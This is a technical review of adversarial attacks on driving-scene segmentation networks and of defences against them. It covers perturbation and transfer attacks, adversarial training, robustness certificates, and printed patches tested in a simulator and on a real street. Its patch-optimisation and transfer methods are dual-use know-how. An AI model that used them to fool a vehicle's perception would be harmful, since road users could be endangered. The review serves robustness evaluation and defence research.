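For a perturbation of 3, 1 and −0.5 with λ = 1, a cap of 3 changes nothing and gives an objective value of 3. A cap of 2 gives ½ · 1² + 2 = 2.5, and a cap of 1 gives ½ · 2² + 1 = 3. The best cap is 2, which changes the perturbation to 2, 1 and −0.5. The full method also keeps the image within the valid brightness range and scales the values individually. A simple interval search finds the cap in at most 29 rounds.

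Rony and colleagues tested ALMA prox on the Cityscapes validation set. The table gives the median and then the average size of the perturbation in brightness levels. A failed attack counts as 255:

| Attack | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer-B3 | DeepLabV3 trained with DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 255 / 236.8 | 255 / 188.2 | – |
| Dense Adversary Generation | 6.30 / 7.51 | 8.83 / 9.02 | 16.99 / 25.81 |
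| PDPGD, an earlier minimum-norm attack | 1.06 / 2.82 | 1.39 / 3.05 | 43.61 / 58.10 |
| ALMA prox | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.81 / 1.01 |

SegFormer is a transformer, a newer type of network than the convolutional ones that most of these studies attacked, and it was almost as easy to fool. No image needed a perturbation of more than 0.55 levels on DeepLabV3+, whose mIoU fell to 2.1%. The median perturbation rose to 1.15 levels on DeepLabV3+ and 3.64 on the adversarially trained network when the attack had to produce a chosen map, which was the same smoothed, typical street layout for every image.

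This precision takes a lot of computing time. ALMA prox ran for 500 iterations, which took 162 seconds per image on DeepLabV3+ and 176 on SegFormer-B3 with a data-centre graphics card. That is about 24 hours for the 500 validation images on SegFormer-B3, the larger model. Dense Adversary Generation, which stops as soon as it succeeds, took about 20 seconds per image on DeepLabV3+, but its perturbations were about 26 times as large.

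Plain PGD's failure in this table shows how much the two kinds of measurement differ. Rony and colleagues gave it 13 budgets per image, chosen by repeated halving, with 40 iterations at each. On most images it never got 99% of the pixels wrong, so its median is 255. In the comparison by Matyasko and colleagues, an attack using the same loss left only 5.3% of the pixels correct at half a brightness level, which on a road is a complete failure of the system. That result still falls short of 99%, and the minimum-norm criterion counts an image with 5% of its pixels correct the same as one the attack never changed. The attack's shorter runs and the full-size images also contributed to the difference.

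A minimum-norm attack suits finding the smallest perturbation that makes a network fail, because one run gives a threshold for each image. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each perturbation size to show how robustness changes with size. It is the natural choice for measuring how much of the segmentation map stays correct under a given perturbation size.

The thresholds are upper bounds, since a better search might find a smaller perturbation that also works. Croce and colleagues checked this on 160 Pascal VOC images by counting those on which an attack failed to reach 99%. On a normally trained UPerNet, ALMA prox did about as well as SEA and the masked loss. On the adversarially trained version at ε = 32, it failed on 77% of the images, while the masked loss with 300 iterations succeeded on all of them. A large perturbation from ALMA prox is therefore little evidence that a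 model is robust, although a small one is solid evidence that it is weak.

Rony and colleagues also acknowledge that none of the attacks they compared produces a valid 8-bit image. Rounding to whole brightness levels would erase a change of 0.24 levels, as well as every perturbation in the ε = 0.25 columns of the Cityscapes comparison above. Of the three budgets in that comparison, only ε = 1 allows a change of a whole level.

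### When the attacker does not know the model

An attacker without the weights can compute a perturbation on a surrogate and hope that it transfers. Being strong on the surrogate is no guarantee. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *FSPGD*, attacked several Cityscapes networks at ε = 8 and tested the resulting images on other networks. These are the mIoU scores for perturbations that they computed on a PSPNet with a 50-layer ResNet base:

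| Attack | Same network | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | FCN, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 65.7% | 67.2% | 57.0% |
| PGD | 1.7% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| SegPGD | 1.1% | 21.6% | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| CosPGD | 0.1% | 25.5% | 28.1% | 28.4% |
| FSPGD | 0.9% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 10.9% |

CosPGD did the most damage to the surrogate but the least to the targets. Across all four surrogates in the study, it transferred worse than plain PGD in 11 of 12 cases. Reweighting the pixels gives SegPGD no real advantage on other networks either. Plain PGD still removed half to two thirds of the targets' mIoU when transferred, but the transferred attacks had 32 times the budget at which CosPGD had already ruined the segmentation of a PSPNet whose weights it could use.

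Park and colleagues argue that attacks transfer badly when they follow the surrogate's final output. Their own attack, FSPGD, ignores the output and works on the features, the lists of numbers that a layer in the middle of the network computes for each position in the image. One part of its loss makes each position's features point in a different direction from those of the clean image. The other part makes positions differ from one another if their features were similar in the clean image, for instance two wheels of the same bicycle. The weight shifts steadily from the second part to the first during the run. (The printed algorithm adds the gradient step, which would make the features more similar; it has to subtract it.)

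In Park and colleagues' tests on Pascal VOC, the comparison between similar objects contributed little to the attack, although they emphasise it because segmentation networks rely on context. With PSPNet as the surrogate, breaking the similarity between objects reduced the mIoU of a DeepLabv3 target to 61.9%. Moving the features away from those of the clean image reduced it to 18.1%, and doing both reduced it to 16.9%.

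The choice of layer made a much greater difference. Attacking a layer near the end of the base network reduced the surrogate's mIoU to 1.9%, but the target's fell only from 82.9% to 72.0%. Presumably, late layers are more specific to each network, while earlier ones respond to shapes and textures that many networks detect in similar ways.

*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the input instead. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one small square in each and blacks out the rest. Each iteration adds up the cross-entropy gradients from five such copies, each with different squares. The surrogate can no longer use the whole scene to correct its labels, and the perturbation depends less on the features that this particular network relies on.

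Song and colleagues report an "attack success rate" that is really the number of mIoU points a network loses. Subtracting it from the clean score gives the mIoU that remains, here on Cityscapes at ε = 8, as a range over three surrogates for each target:

| Attack | PSPNet, clean 60.6% | DeepLabV3+, clean 64.1% |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 40–45% | 20–26% |
| CosPGD | 40–42% | 13–20% |
| EBAD, which uses several surrogates at once | 18–24% | 10–14% |
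| SegTrans | 10–12% | 4–10% |

SegTrans lowers both targets' scores to about that of a fixed template that is the same for every image. The 4% for DeepLabV3+ looks doubtful. It comes from an FCN surrogate, and two other surrogates left DeepLabV3+ with about 10%, even though all three gave almost the same results on the other targets with the same base network.

CosPGD transfers slightly better than PGD in five of the six cases here, whereas Park and colleagues found the opposite. They tested none of these six surrogate-target pairs, so both results could be correct, but the evidence does not support a general rule that stronger white-box attacks transfer worse.

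The attacks also differ in how much of their equal budgets they use. Song and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the average change to the image grows, of about 38 decibels for PGD and 30.6 for SegTrans. These ratios correspond to typical changes of about 3.2 and 7.5 brightness levels, so SegTrans changes nearly every pixel value by close to the limit of 8. Some of SegTrans's advantage may come from this stronger disturbance, which is also easier to see. Stronger disturbance can't account for all of the advantage, because EBAD transfers much better than PGD with hardly any more noise.

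Song and colleagues did not test FSPGD, but both studies transferred perturbations between PSPNets with 50-layer and 101-layer ResNet bases. On Cityscapes, FSPGD left an mIoU of 5.0% on the larger network and 2.4% on the smaller one, while SegTrans left 8.4% and 8.9%. On Pascal VOC, SegTrans did more damage to the larger network and FSPGD to the smaller one. These figures suggest that FSPGD is stronger on street scenes, but they do not establish which attack is better because the networks' clean scores differ between the studies.

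Both studies make the attacker's task easier than it would be against a production car. The surrogates and targets label the same classes on the same public dataset, and many use base networks from the same family. FSPGD was less effective when transferred from a ResNet surrogate to the less similar VGG-based FCN, where the mIoU after the attack was roughly two to five times as high as on the ResNet targets. A manufacturer's network would probably have a different design, private training images and its own list of classes.

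Adversarial training can weaken transfer much further. Croce and colleagues used the masked loss to compute perturbations on a normally trained Segmenter, another transformer, and applied them to an adversarially trained Segmenter. At ε = 8 on ADE20K, these perturbations lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.6%. Perturbations from an adversarially trained surrogate lowered it to 63.1%, and SEA, with access to the target's weights, lowered it to 33.3%. The masked loss was not designed for transfer, however. When Song and colleagues adversarially trained a DeepLabV3+ against FGSM or SegPGD, transferred perturbations from SegTrans still kept its mIoU on Pascal VOC below 40%.

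## Training and certifying segmentation models against these attacks

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the network in its current state and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. It looks for weights θ that

minimise the average over the training images of [the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with every component of δ between −ε and +ε

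Adversarial training uses a few attack steps to approximate the inner maximum, the highest loss an allowed perturbation can cause, because nobody can compute it exactly. The network therefore learns to resist only the perturbations those steps can find.

### More pixels, more attack steps

The inner attack on a classifier only has to change one label per image. Croce and colleagues crop their Pascal VOC training images to 473×473 pixels, so an attack on a segmentation network has 223,729 labels to change. A short attack flips only some of them, so the network trains on a loss well below the true maximum. Two attack steps and 50 epochs (passes through the training data) are enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust. Croce and colleagues trained a segmentation network with the same number of steps and epochs, and it kept only 2.6% of its pixels correct at ε = 4. Gu and colleagues add that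 single-step attacks, which several groups have used successfully to train classifiers, are too weak for segmentation.

Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training with k steps takes k + 1 times as long as normal training. Three steps make training take four times as long, and seven steps eight times. Training against the 300-step attacks that researchers now use for testing would take 301 times as long.

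### DDC-AT and SegPGD training

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, made the first thorough attempt to train segmentation models against attacks. Their baseline fills half of each batch with clean images, to preserve accuracy on ordinary input, and half with images attacked by three steps of I-FGSM at ε ≈ 8. A PSPNet's mIoU on clean Cityscapes images still fell from 74.6% to 69.0%.

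DDC-AT was meant to recover some of this loss. During training, the network has two output branches on a shared base. Clean pixels whose predicted label changes under attack go to the auxiliary branch, and all other pixels, including every pixel of attacked images, go to the main branch. A third branch learns to predict this assignment. As training continues, the attack changes fewer labels, so nearly all pixels end up in the main branch. The developer can then discard the other two branches, which makes the finished network as fast as an ordinary one.

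Xu and colleagues reported that their defended network had an mIoU of 71.7% on clean Cityscapes images and 28.7% after six attack steps, compared with 2.1% for the undefended network after the same attack. Their tables stop at six steps, but they wrote that continuing to 10 or 20 steps on Pascal VOC changed the mean mIoU by no more than 2.5 points. Gu and colleagues could not confirm this when they attacked the released Pascal VOC model. Xu and colleagues had reported 33.8% for their PSPNet after six steps, but Gu and colleagues measured 28.5% after 10, 19.0% after 20 and 10.5% after 100.

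They then trained networks of their own with the same half-and-half batches but used SegPGD as the inner attack. These are their mIoU scores for a PSPNet on Cityscapes at ε ≈ 8:

| Training | Clean | 10 steps of PGD | 100 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.3% | 28.8% | 4.0% |
| DDC-AT, 3 steps | 71.9% | 24.4% | 13.0% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.0% | 33.5% | 13.0% |
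| PGD, 7 steps | 69.9% | 26.0% | 22.8% |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.2% | 27.1% | 23.1% |

A 10-step attack test wrongly ranks the network trained with three-step PGD above the one trained with seven-step PGD. After 100 attack steps, the first network's score falls almost to zero, while the second's drops only three more points. Training with SegPGD instead of plain PGD helps a good deal at three steps, but at seven its advantage shrinks to 0.3 points.

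### PIR-AT: starting from a robust classifier

A segmentation network usually starts training from a base network that already classifies ImageNet photographs. That classifier is normally not robust at all, so adversarial training has to correct its weaknesses while teaching it a new task. Croce and colleagues started instead from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, a method they call PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training). The layers after the base still start from random weights.

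Croce and colleagues attack every training image using PGD with ordinary cross-entropy loss and ε = 4. They also tried the losses that make their own attacks strong, but these didn't improve the training.

The table gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU for a UPerNet on Pascal VOC, with SEA as the attack. Cost is the number of epochs times k + 1, so 50 epochs of normal training would count as 50:

| Base network | Steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
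|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Normal | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Normal | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| Normal | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

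When training starts from a robust classifier, 50 epochs achieve as much as 300 without one, which is the sixfold saving that Croce and colleagues claim. That figure excludes the training of the robust classifier itself, which is fair for a developer who can download one but less so for a manufacturer that would have to train its own. Clean accuracy falls only slightly, with the five-step PIR-AT model scoring two points below the 77.2% mIoU of a normally trained UPerNet.

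Robustness also depends heavily on the choice of network. A PSPNet with a ResNet-50 base, trained by PIR-AT with five steps, has a clean mIoU of 68.9% and keeps 47.7% at ε = 4 but only 11.2% at ε = 8. Its starting classifier was also weaker, with 35% robust accuracy on ImageNet against 49.5% for the UPerNet's. On ADE20K, the UPerNet's mIoU falls from 31.7% to 17.2% at ε = 4 and 4.9% at ε = 8. Croce and colleagues trained no model on Cityscapes, so they published no street-scene score for the best-supported defence in this group.

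### Ten attacks on 22 defended models

Robust classifiers normally make more errors on ordinary images than non-robust ones, but the published robust segmentation models seemed to lose almost no accuracy on them. This made Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity suspicious, and in 2024 they re-tested these models, 22 in all, at ε = 8 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*.

Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. Four came from a version of SEA with four losses. Another four were ALMA prox, PDPGD and two settings of Dense Adversary Generation. These do not limit the size of the perturbation, so the team shrank any that exceeded ε = 8. The team designed the last two attacks, which run for 200 iterations and replace PGD's fixed step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each value. One raises the cross-entropy, and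 the other lowers the cosine similarity between the scores and the true labels.

These are the results for PSPNet on Cityscapes, before and after the attacks. "Half" and "all" give the share of attacked images in each training batch:

| Training | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 0.0 | 52.6 → 0.0 |
| DDC-AT (half) | 92.8 → 0.0 | 63.9 → 0.0 | 51.0 → 0.0 |
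| PGD, half | 92.5 → 0.0 | 61.9 → 0.0 | 49.1 → 0.0 |
| SegPGD, half | 91.8 → 0.0 | 59.7 → 0.0 | 47.3 → 0.0 |
| PGD, all | 83.8 → 51.5 | 32.7 → 16.4 | 33.1 → 17.6 |
| SegPGD, all | 83.3 → 69.8 | 31.2 → 20.3 | 32.4 → 22.7 |

Every model trained on half-clean batches lost all its accuracy under attack, and the results for DeepLabv3 and Pascal VOC are much the same. The tests used the DDC-AT models that Xu and colleagues had released. Halmosi and colleagues trained their own copies of the SegPGD models with the original code, because Gu and colleagues had not published their models. The copies seem to use three attack steps, so the 23.1% that Gu and colleagues reported for seven-step training has not been re-tested directly here. That figure comes from a single attack run for 100 steps, though, so it is best read as an upper limit.

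Training without clean images gave the networks some real robustness, but it halved their mIoU on clean images, which would rule them out for use in a car. Their mIoU under attack was 20.3%, about twice the score of a fixed template, and the accompanying high pixel accuracy came mostly from large surfaces. On Pascal VOC, a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images classified 46.2% of all pixels correctly under attack but only 9.1% of non-background pixels.

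The defenders' tests therefore failed in several ways. Xu and colleagues stopped after too few steps. Gu and colleagues ran many more, but their strongest tests were all variants of PGD, and Halmosi and colleagues found that different models are vulnerable to different attacks, with no single attack strongest against every model. The usual scores also hide damage to small objects, which is why the table has a third column.

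An attack that erases a small object can lower the image-wise mIoU much more than the usual mIoU. Suppose one image shows a near pedestrian of 10,000 pixels, another shows a distant one of 100, and an attack erases only the distant one. The usual mIoU pools the pixels of both images, so the IoU for pedestrians is 10,000/10,100, or 99%. The image-wise mIoU averages the IoU of each image, which gives (100% + 0%)/2, or 50%.

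The two UPerNet models trained with PIR-AT had the highest pixel accuracy under attack in the study, and they did not collapse as the others did. But their image-wise mIoU was low, and Halmosi and colleagues suggest that such models segment large objects well at the expense of small ones. In a street scene, the small objects include pedestrians who are still far enough away for the car to brake.

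### EroSeg-AT

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (January 2026) goes back to the idea that a better inner attack makes a more robust network. EroSeg attacks only pixels that the network labels correctly with a confidence below a threshold, and the threshold rises at each step t:

τ(t) = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

The confidence threshold starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 after one, two and three steps, so the perturbation spreads from pixels with less confident predictions to those with more confident ones. A three-step attack never directly targets a pixel above 98% confidence, but this probably matters little, since attacking pixels at full confidence had almost no effect in the paper's test. Foreground pixels get a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.

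The paper reports these mIoU scores for seven-step training at ε = 8:

| Network and data | Normal, clean | EroSeg-AT, clean | EroSeg-AT, PGD 10 steps | EroSeg-AT, PGD 20 steps | PGD training, PGD 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, Cityscapes | 59.2% | 51.6% | 31.6% | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| DeepLabV3, Cityscapes | 60.1% | 50.9% | 33.1% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| PSPNet, Pascal VOC | 72.8% | 63.3% | 32.7% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
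| DeepLabV3, Pascal VOC | 76.2% | 71.5% | 39.9% | 26.6% | 25.1% |

EroSeg-AT beats plain PGD training in every row of the table, and in clean accuracy too. But the scores fall by 8 to 13 points between 10 and 20 steps, so the attack was far from converged when the test stopped, and further steps might remove much more than the lead of 0.7 to 3.9 points. The only other attack tested is CW, an older method developed for classifiers, which did less damage than PGD. The training objective also keeps a term for clean images, much like the half-clean batches that left DDC-AT with no robustness. None of this proves that EroSeg-AT fails, but its supporting evidence is the kind that DDC-AT had in 2020, and testing it with SEA would be more informative than all the existing results.

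### What a certificate guarantees

Each test of DDC-AT gave a lower score than the one before, and no test could have ruled out a stronger attack, because an attack shows only that accuracy can fall at least as low as the measured score. A certificate proves that, for a given image, no perturbation within the budget can push the accuracy below a stated value, even if it comes from an attack not yet invented.

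Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, get such proofs by constraining every layer of the network so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network then has a known Lipschitz constant L, so a change of length d in the image moves the scores by at most L·d. This length is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of all squared changes), whereas ε has so far measured the largest single change.

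Suppose a pixel's highest score leads the next by m. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower one score by m/2 and raise the other by m/2, which is a move of length m/√2. The image must therefore change by at least

R = m / (√2 · L)

before this pixel can change its label. A pixel that is already wrong has R = 0.

An attacker who flips several pixels must change a separate set of scores for each one, and the squared lengths of these changes add up. The program sorts the pixels by R and adds up the values of R², smallest first, until the sum exceeds the squared budget. For five pixels with R = 0, 0.03, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.2 and a budget of 0.1, the running totals are 0, 0.0009, 0.0025, 0.0089 and 0.0489, and the limit is 0.01. At worst, four pixels end up wrong, so the certified accuracy is 20%. Summing the squares helps the defender on a large image. If every pixel had an R of only 0.001,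 a budget of 0.1 could flip at most (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000 of them, about 1% of a 1024×1024 image.

The older route to a certificate is randomised smoothing. SegCertify, the version that Massena and colleagues compare with, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and certifies the pixels whose label wins clearly enough. Its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, here 99.9%. On Cityscapes the two methods certified these shares of pixels as correct:

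| Budget (Euclidean length) | Lipschitz network | Time per image | SegCertify, best setting | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.8% | about 0.1 s | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | 77.3% | about 0.1 s | 84.8% | 63 s |

Smoothing certifies more pixels, partly because it can use an unconstrained and more accurate network, but a minute per frame is too slow for driving. In a test on pet photographs that used the same Lipschitz network for both methods, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to do better than the direct bound.

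The constraint lowers accuracy even without an attack. A Lipschitz network that Massena and colleagues trained purely for accuracy had an mIoU of 51.8% on Cityscapes, against 64.6% for the same design without the constraint, and its labels were still too fragile to certify at useful budgets. The certified networks are even less accurate, in exchange for larger gaps between scores. Results are worst for small classes. For "person", the IoU is 47.4% without an attack, and the guaranteed IoU is 31.8% at a budget of 0.01 and 3.8% at 0.1. The table's figure of 81.8% of pixels therefore does not rule out losing nearly every pedestrian.

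The program can't compute certified accuracy in a moving car because the correct labels are unknown. It can still certify stability, which is the share of pixels that would keep their present label under any attack within the budget, whether or not that label is correct.

The certified budgets are tiny beside those of the attacks. A 1024×1024 colour image has about 3.1 million values. Changing each of them by one brightness level gives a perturbation of length √3,145,728 / 255, or about 7.0:

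| Change to every colour value | Euclidean length | Multiple of the 0.1 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 levels | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.25 levels | 1.7 | 17 |
| 1 level | 7.0 | 70 |
| 8 levels | 55.6 | 556 |

The *TsallisPGD* paper tested six losses on Cityscapes. At the smallest budget, 0.25 levels, four of the six cut a normally trained PSPNet's pixel accuracy to below 10%. Values in an ordinary 8-bit image can change only by whole levels, so the 0.1 budget allows a one-level change in at most 650 of the 3.1 million values.

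That comparison is somewhat unfair to the Lipschitz network, because the attacks ran against networks without its constraint. The bound also assumes that an attacker can move the scores in any direction by up to L·d, but many such movements correspond to no image. When Massena and colleagues attacked their own network on 500 pet photographs with ALMA prox's predecessor and two other methods, its accuracy stayed above the certified value, and the gap widened as the budget grew.

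## Printed patches in driving scenes

To add noise to a whole image, an attacker must control the camera's data, because every pixel has to change by a chosen amount. Someone at the roadside can only add an object to the scene, such as a poster that fills part of the picture. The poster may have any colours, so the patch's area limits this attack instead of a budget ε. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) tested how far a patch's effect extends beyond the patch itself, first on Cityscapes images, then in a driving simulator and finally on a street. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022), from the same group in Pisa, added pairs of patches, targeted attacks and a detector. Both papers concentrate on ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three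 networks fast enough to run in a car.

### How the patch is optimised

The patch starts as random pixels. In each round, the program slightly alters its appearance, for instance by adding noise. A placement function, η, then chooses which part of the image the patch will cover, and the program replaces those pixels with the patch. The network labels the patched image x̃, and backpropagation gives the slope of the loss for each of the patch's colour values. The program adds up these slopes over many images and random settings and updates the patch:

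δ ← clip(δ + α · Σ ∇δ L(f(x̃), y))

Here α is the step size and f is the network. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Arnab and colleagues used to get round JPEG compression. Since the sum runs over many images, it produces one patch for all of them.

On Cityscapes, Nesti and colleagues varied the patch's size between 80% and 120% and moved its centre by at most half the patch's width and height from the middle of the image. They kept this range narrow to make the optimisation stable, but it leaves out the edges of the image, where most roadside billboards appear.

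The *Supplementary material* (2022) by Nesti and colleagues defines two further terms meant to help the patch survive printing and filming. The smoothness term adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, while 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.18. Lowering this term removes fine noise, which the printer and the camera would blur anyway. The non-printability term multiplies together a pixel's distances to all the colours the printer can produce, so it is zero for a printable colour. Nesti and colleagues found this term unnecessary, so they gave it a weight of zero in their experiments.

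### Weighting the pixels that are still correct

As in the noise attacks, pixels that are already wrong dominate the gradient of plain cross-entropy. Nesti and colleagues ignore the pixels under the patch and divide the rest into those the network still labels correctly and those it labels wrongly. They compute a gradient for each group, scale both to length 1 and combine them:

γ · g_correct/‖g_correct‖ + (1 − γ) · g_wrong/‖g_wrong‖

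They set γ to the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. (Their text describes the first group as misclassified, but their formula defines it as the correct pixels.)

In the earlier example, plain cross-entropy darkened a colour value because 80 correct pixels pulled it up by 8 and 20 wrong ones pulled it down by 19.8. If the patch consisted of only this value, scaling would reduce both pulls to 1. With γ = 0.8, the upward pull would then have a weight of 0.8 and the downward pull 0.2, so the attack would brighten the value.

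SegPGD, published in the same year, shifts weight to misclassified pixels on a fixed schedule. This attack shifts weight only as it succeeds, so against a resistant network the weight stays on the correctly classified pixels.

In a test on ICNet with EOT, the new loss converged after about 25 passes through the training images. With cross-entropy, the mIoU was still falling slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours. Every fixed γ from 0.5 to 1 also did better than cross-entropy, so separating the two groups matters more than the exact weight.

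### Patches pasted into Cityscapes images

Rossolini and colleagues optimised patches on 250 training images and tested them on the 500 validation images. The table gives the mIoU outside the patch, first with a patch of random pixels and then with the optimised one:

| Network | No patch | 150×300 pixels | 200×400 pixels | 300×600 pixels | Two patches of 212×424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 76 → 62% | 75 → 55% | 75 → 43% | 68 → 21% |
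| BiSeNet | 69% | 67 → 48% | 67 → 32% | 65 → 22% | 60 → 20% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 77 → 70% | 77 → 63% | 76 → 53% | 72 → 35% |

The single patches cover 2.1%, 3.8% and 8.6% of the image. A random patch lowers the score by at most 4 points, so most of the loss comes from the optimised pattern rather than from hiding part of the street. The pair in the last column covers the same area as the largest single patch but does far more damage to ICNet and DDRNet. This is expected if the damage stays close to each patch, because two patches disturb two separate regions.

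PSPNet, which is too slow for real-time use, did much worse. In the tests by Nesti and colleagues, its mIoU fell from 73% with a random 200×400 patch to 23% with an optimised one, and from 67% to 1% at 300×600. These scores seem to include the pixels under the patch, but the larger patch covers only 8.6% of the image, so it must have ruined almost the whole segmentation map to bring the score down to 1%.

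Producing a specific error was harder than causing any error at all. Rossolini and colleagues tried to make the networks label road as pavement, and to erase pedestrians using the nearest-neighbour filling of Metzen and colleagues. Patches computed for one image at a time cut DDRNet's IoU for road from 97% to 0% and for pedestrians from 65% to 26%. Using the same patches on every image still cut the IoU for road from 98% to 12%, but the IoU for pedestrians only from 89% to 88%. The largest fall for pedestrians that these shared patches caused on any of the three networks was 15 points, on BiSeNet. By contrast, Metzen's universal noise, which covers the whole image, had hidden most pedestrian pixels on FCN-8s.

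### Billboards in a simulator

A pasted patch always faces the viewer, but a car sees a real billboard from changing angles and distances. Nesti and colleagues therefore put three billboards into a town in CARLA, an open driving simulator. CARLA supplies the exact position and orientation of the billboard and the camera, which the program needs to place the patch with the correct geometry.

For each corner of the billboard, one matrix converts its position from the billboard's coordinates to the town's, and a second converts it from the town's coordinates to the camera's. If the corner then lies X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, it appears in the image at

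u = f · X/Z + w/2

v = f · Y/Z + h/2

where w and h are the image's width and height and f is the focal length in pixels. At CARLA's default viewing angle of 90°, f is half the image width, or 1,024 pixels here. A billboard 7.5 metres wide that faces the camera is therefore 1,024 × 7.5/20 = 384 pixels wide from 20 metres and 192 from 40 metres. When the camera sees it at an angle, the nearer edge has a smaller Z and appears taller. The program stretches the patch to fit the four corners, and the gradient passes back through this stretching to the patch's own pixels.

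Nesti and colleagues call this the scene-specific attack. It replaces the random placements of EOT with the views that a car would have of one particular billboard. For the test, they attached the finished patch, 3.75 by 7.5 metres, to the billboard inside the simulator, which then rendered it like any other surface. These are the mIoU scores in per cent for four kinds of patch, in the order random, optimised without EOT, optimised with EOT and scene-specific:

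| Network | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 51 / 51 / 49 / 48 | 64 / 64 / 61 / 61 | 63 / 63 / 59 / 59 |
| BiSeNet | 44 / 42 / 36 / 31 | 60 / 60 / 58 / 58 | 47 / 46 / 46 / 45 |
| DDRNet | 51 / 50 / 46 / 46 | 62 / 62 / 52 / 49 | 65 / 65 / 58 / 59 |

These scores include the patch area. They are low even with a random patch, partly because some classes occupy only a few pixels in these scenes and can have an IoU of zero.

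Patches optimised without EOT had almost no effect, although they had been the strongest on Cityscapes, where the largest cut DDRNet's mIoU to 9%, compared with 45% for the patch made with EOT. A test that only pastes patches into photographs can therefore rank them in the wrong order for use in a scene.

The scene-specific patch lowered mIoU by between 2 and 13 points more than a random patch did, and by more than 6 in only two of the nine cases. With one billboard, the exact geometry did better than EOT in four cases, equally well in four and slightly worse in one, so it helped less than Rossolini and colleagues claim when they write that it outperforms EOT in every setting. With two billboards of the same size, which doubled the area, it did better in all nine, and BiSeNet's mIoU in the first scene fell from 39% with random patches to 23%.

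The difference in effect between pasted and simulated patches varied by network. ICNet lost 14 points to the smallest pasted patch on Cityscapes and only 3 or 4 to a single simulated billboard. DDRNet lost 7 points on Cityscapes and between 5 and 13 in the simulator. The two settings use different images and differently trained weights, so the results don't establish a fixed reduction in effect from pasted to rendered patches.

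### A poster on a real street

For the outdoor test, the group recorded 1,000 images with a dashboard camera in their city. They optimised a patch on these images against ICNet, printed it as a one-by-two-metre poster and filmed it from an approaching car. The images were unlabelled, so the optimisation used ICNet's output on the unpatched images as the correct answer. For the same reason, there is no mIoU for the outdoor test.

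Rossolini and colleagues instead covered the poster in each frame with white pixels and ran ICNet again. They measured the poster's effect as the share of pixels outside it whose labels differed between the two versions. This share was below 15% in the earlier frames and grew as the car came closer. Unlike a random poster, the poster changed the labels of a sizeable area around it, but distant parts of the street kept theirs.

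The poster had a fourteenth of the simulated billboard's area. It would have to be about 5 metres from the camera to look as wide as that billboard does from 20 metres. Nesti and colleagues conclude that the weak real-world effect casts doubt on the practical relevance of such attacks, but they warn in the supplement that a legal billboard could be larger and the threat real. The real-world test covered one poster, one network and one street, which is too little to show whether such attacks matter in practice. They chose ICNet because its output on their own images looked good, and BiSeNet or PSPNet might have done worse.

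*On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports another test with a printed patch, but on simple shapes instead of traffic. A patch attached to a real cylinder made the network label the cylinder as a cube. Changing the label of the object that carries the patch is much easier than changing the labels of a street around it.

Rossolini and colleagues also used the outdoor frames to test a detector, which builds on their observation that effective patches produce unusually large activations inside the network. It takes the largest activation at each position in the layer where the network's parallel branches first join. It then compares these values with their usual range on clean images, adds up the extreme ones and raises an alarm if the sum is too high. On Cityscapes, it separated clean from attacked images perfectly for BiSeNet,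 with little extra computing time.

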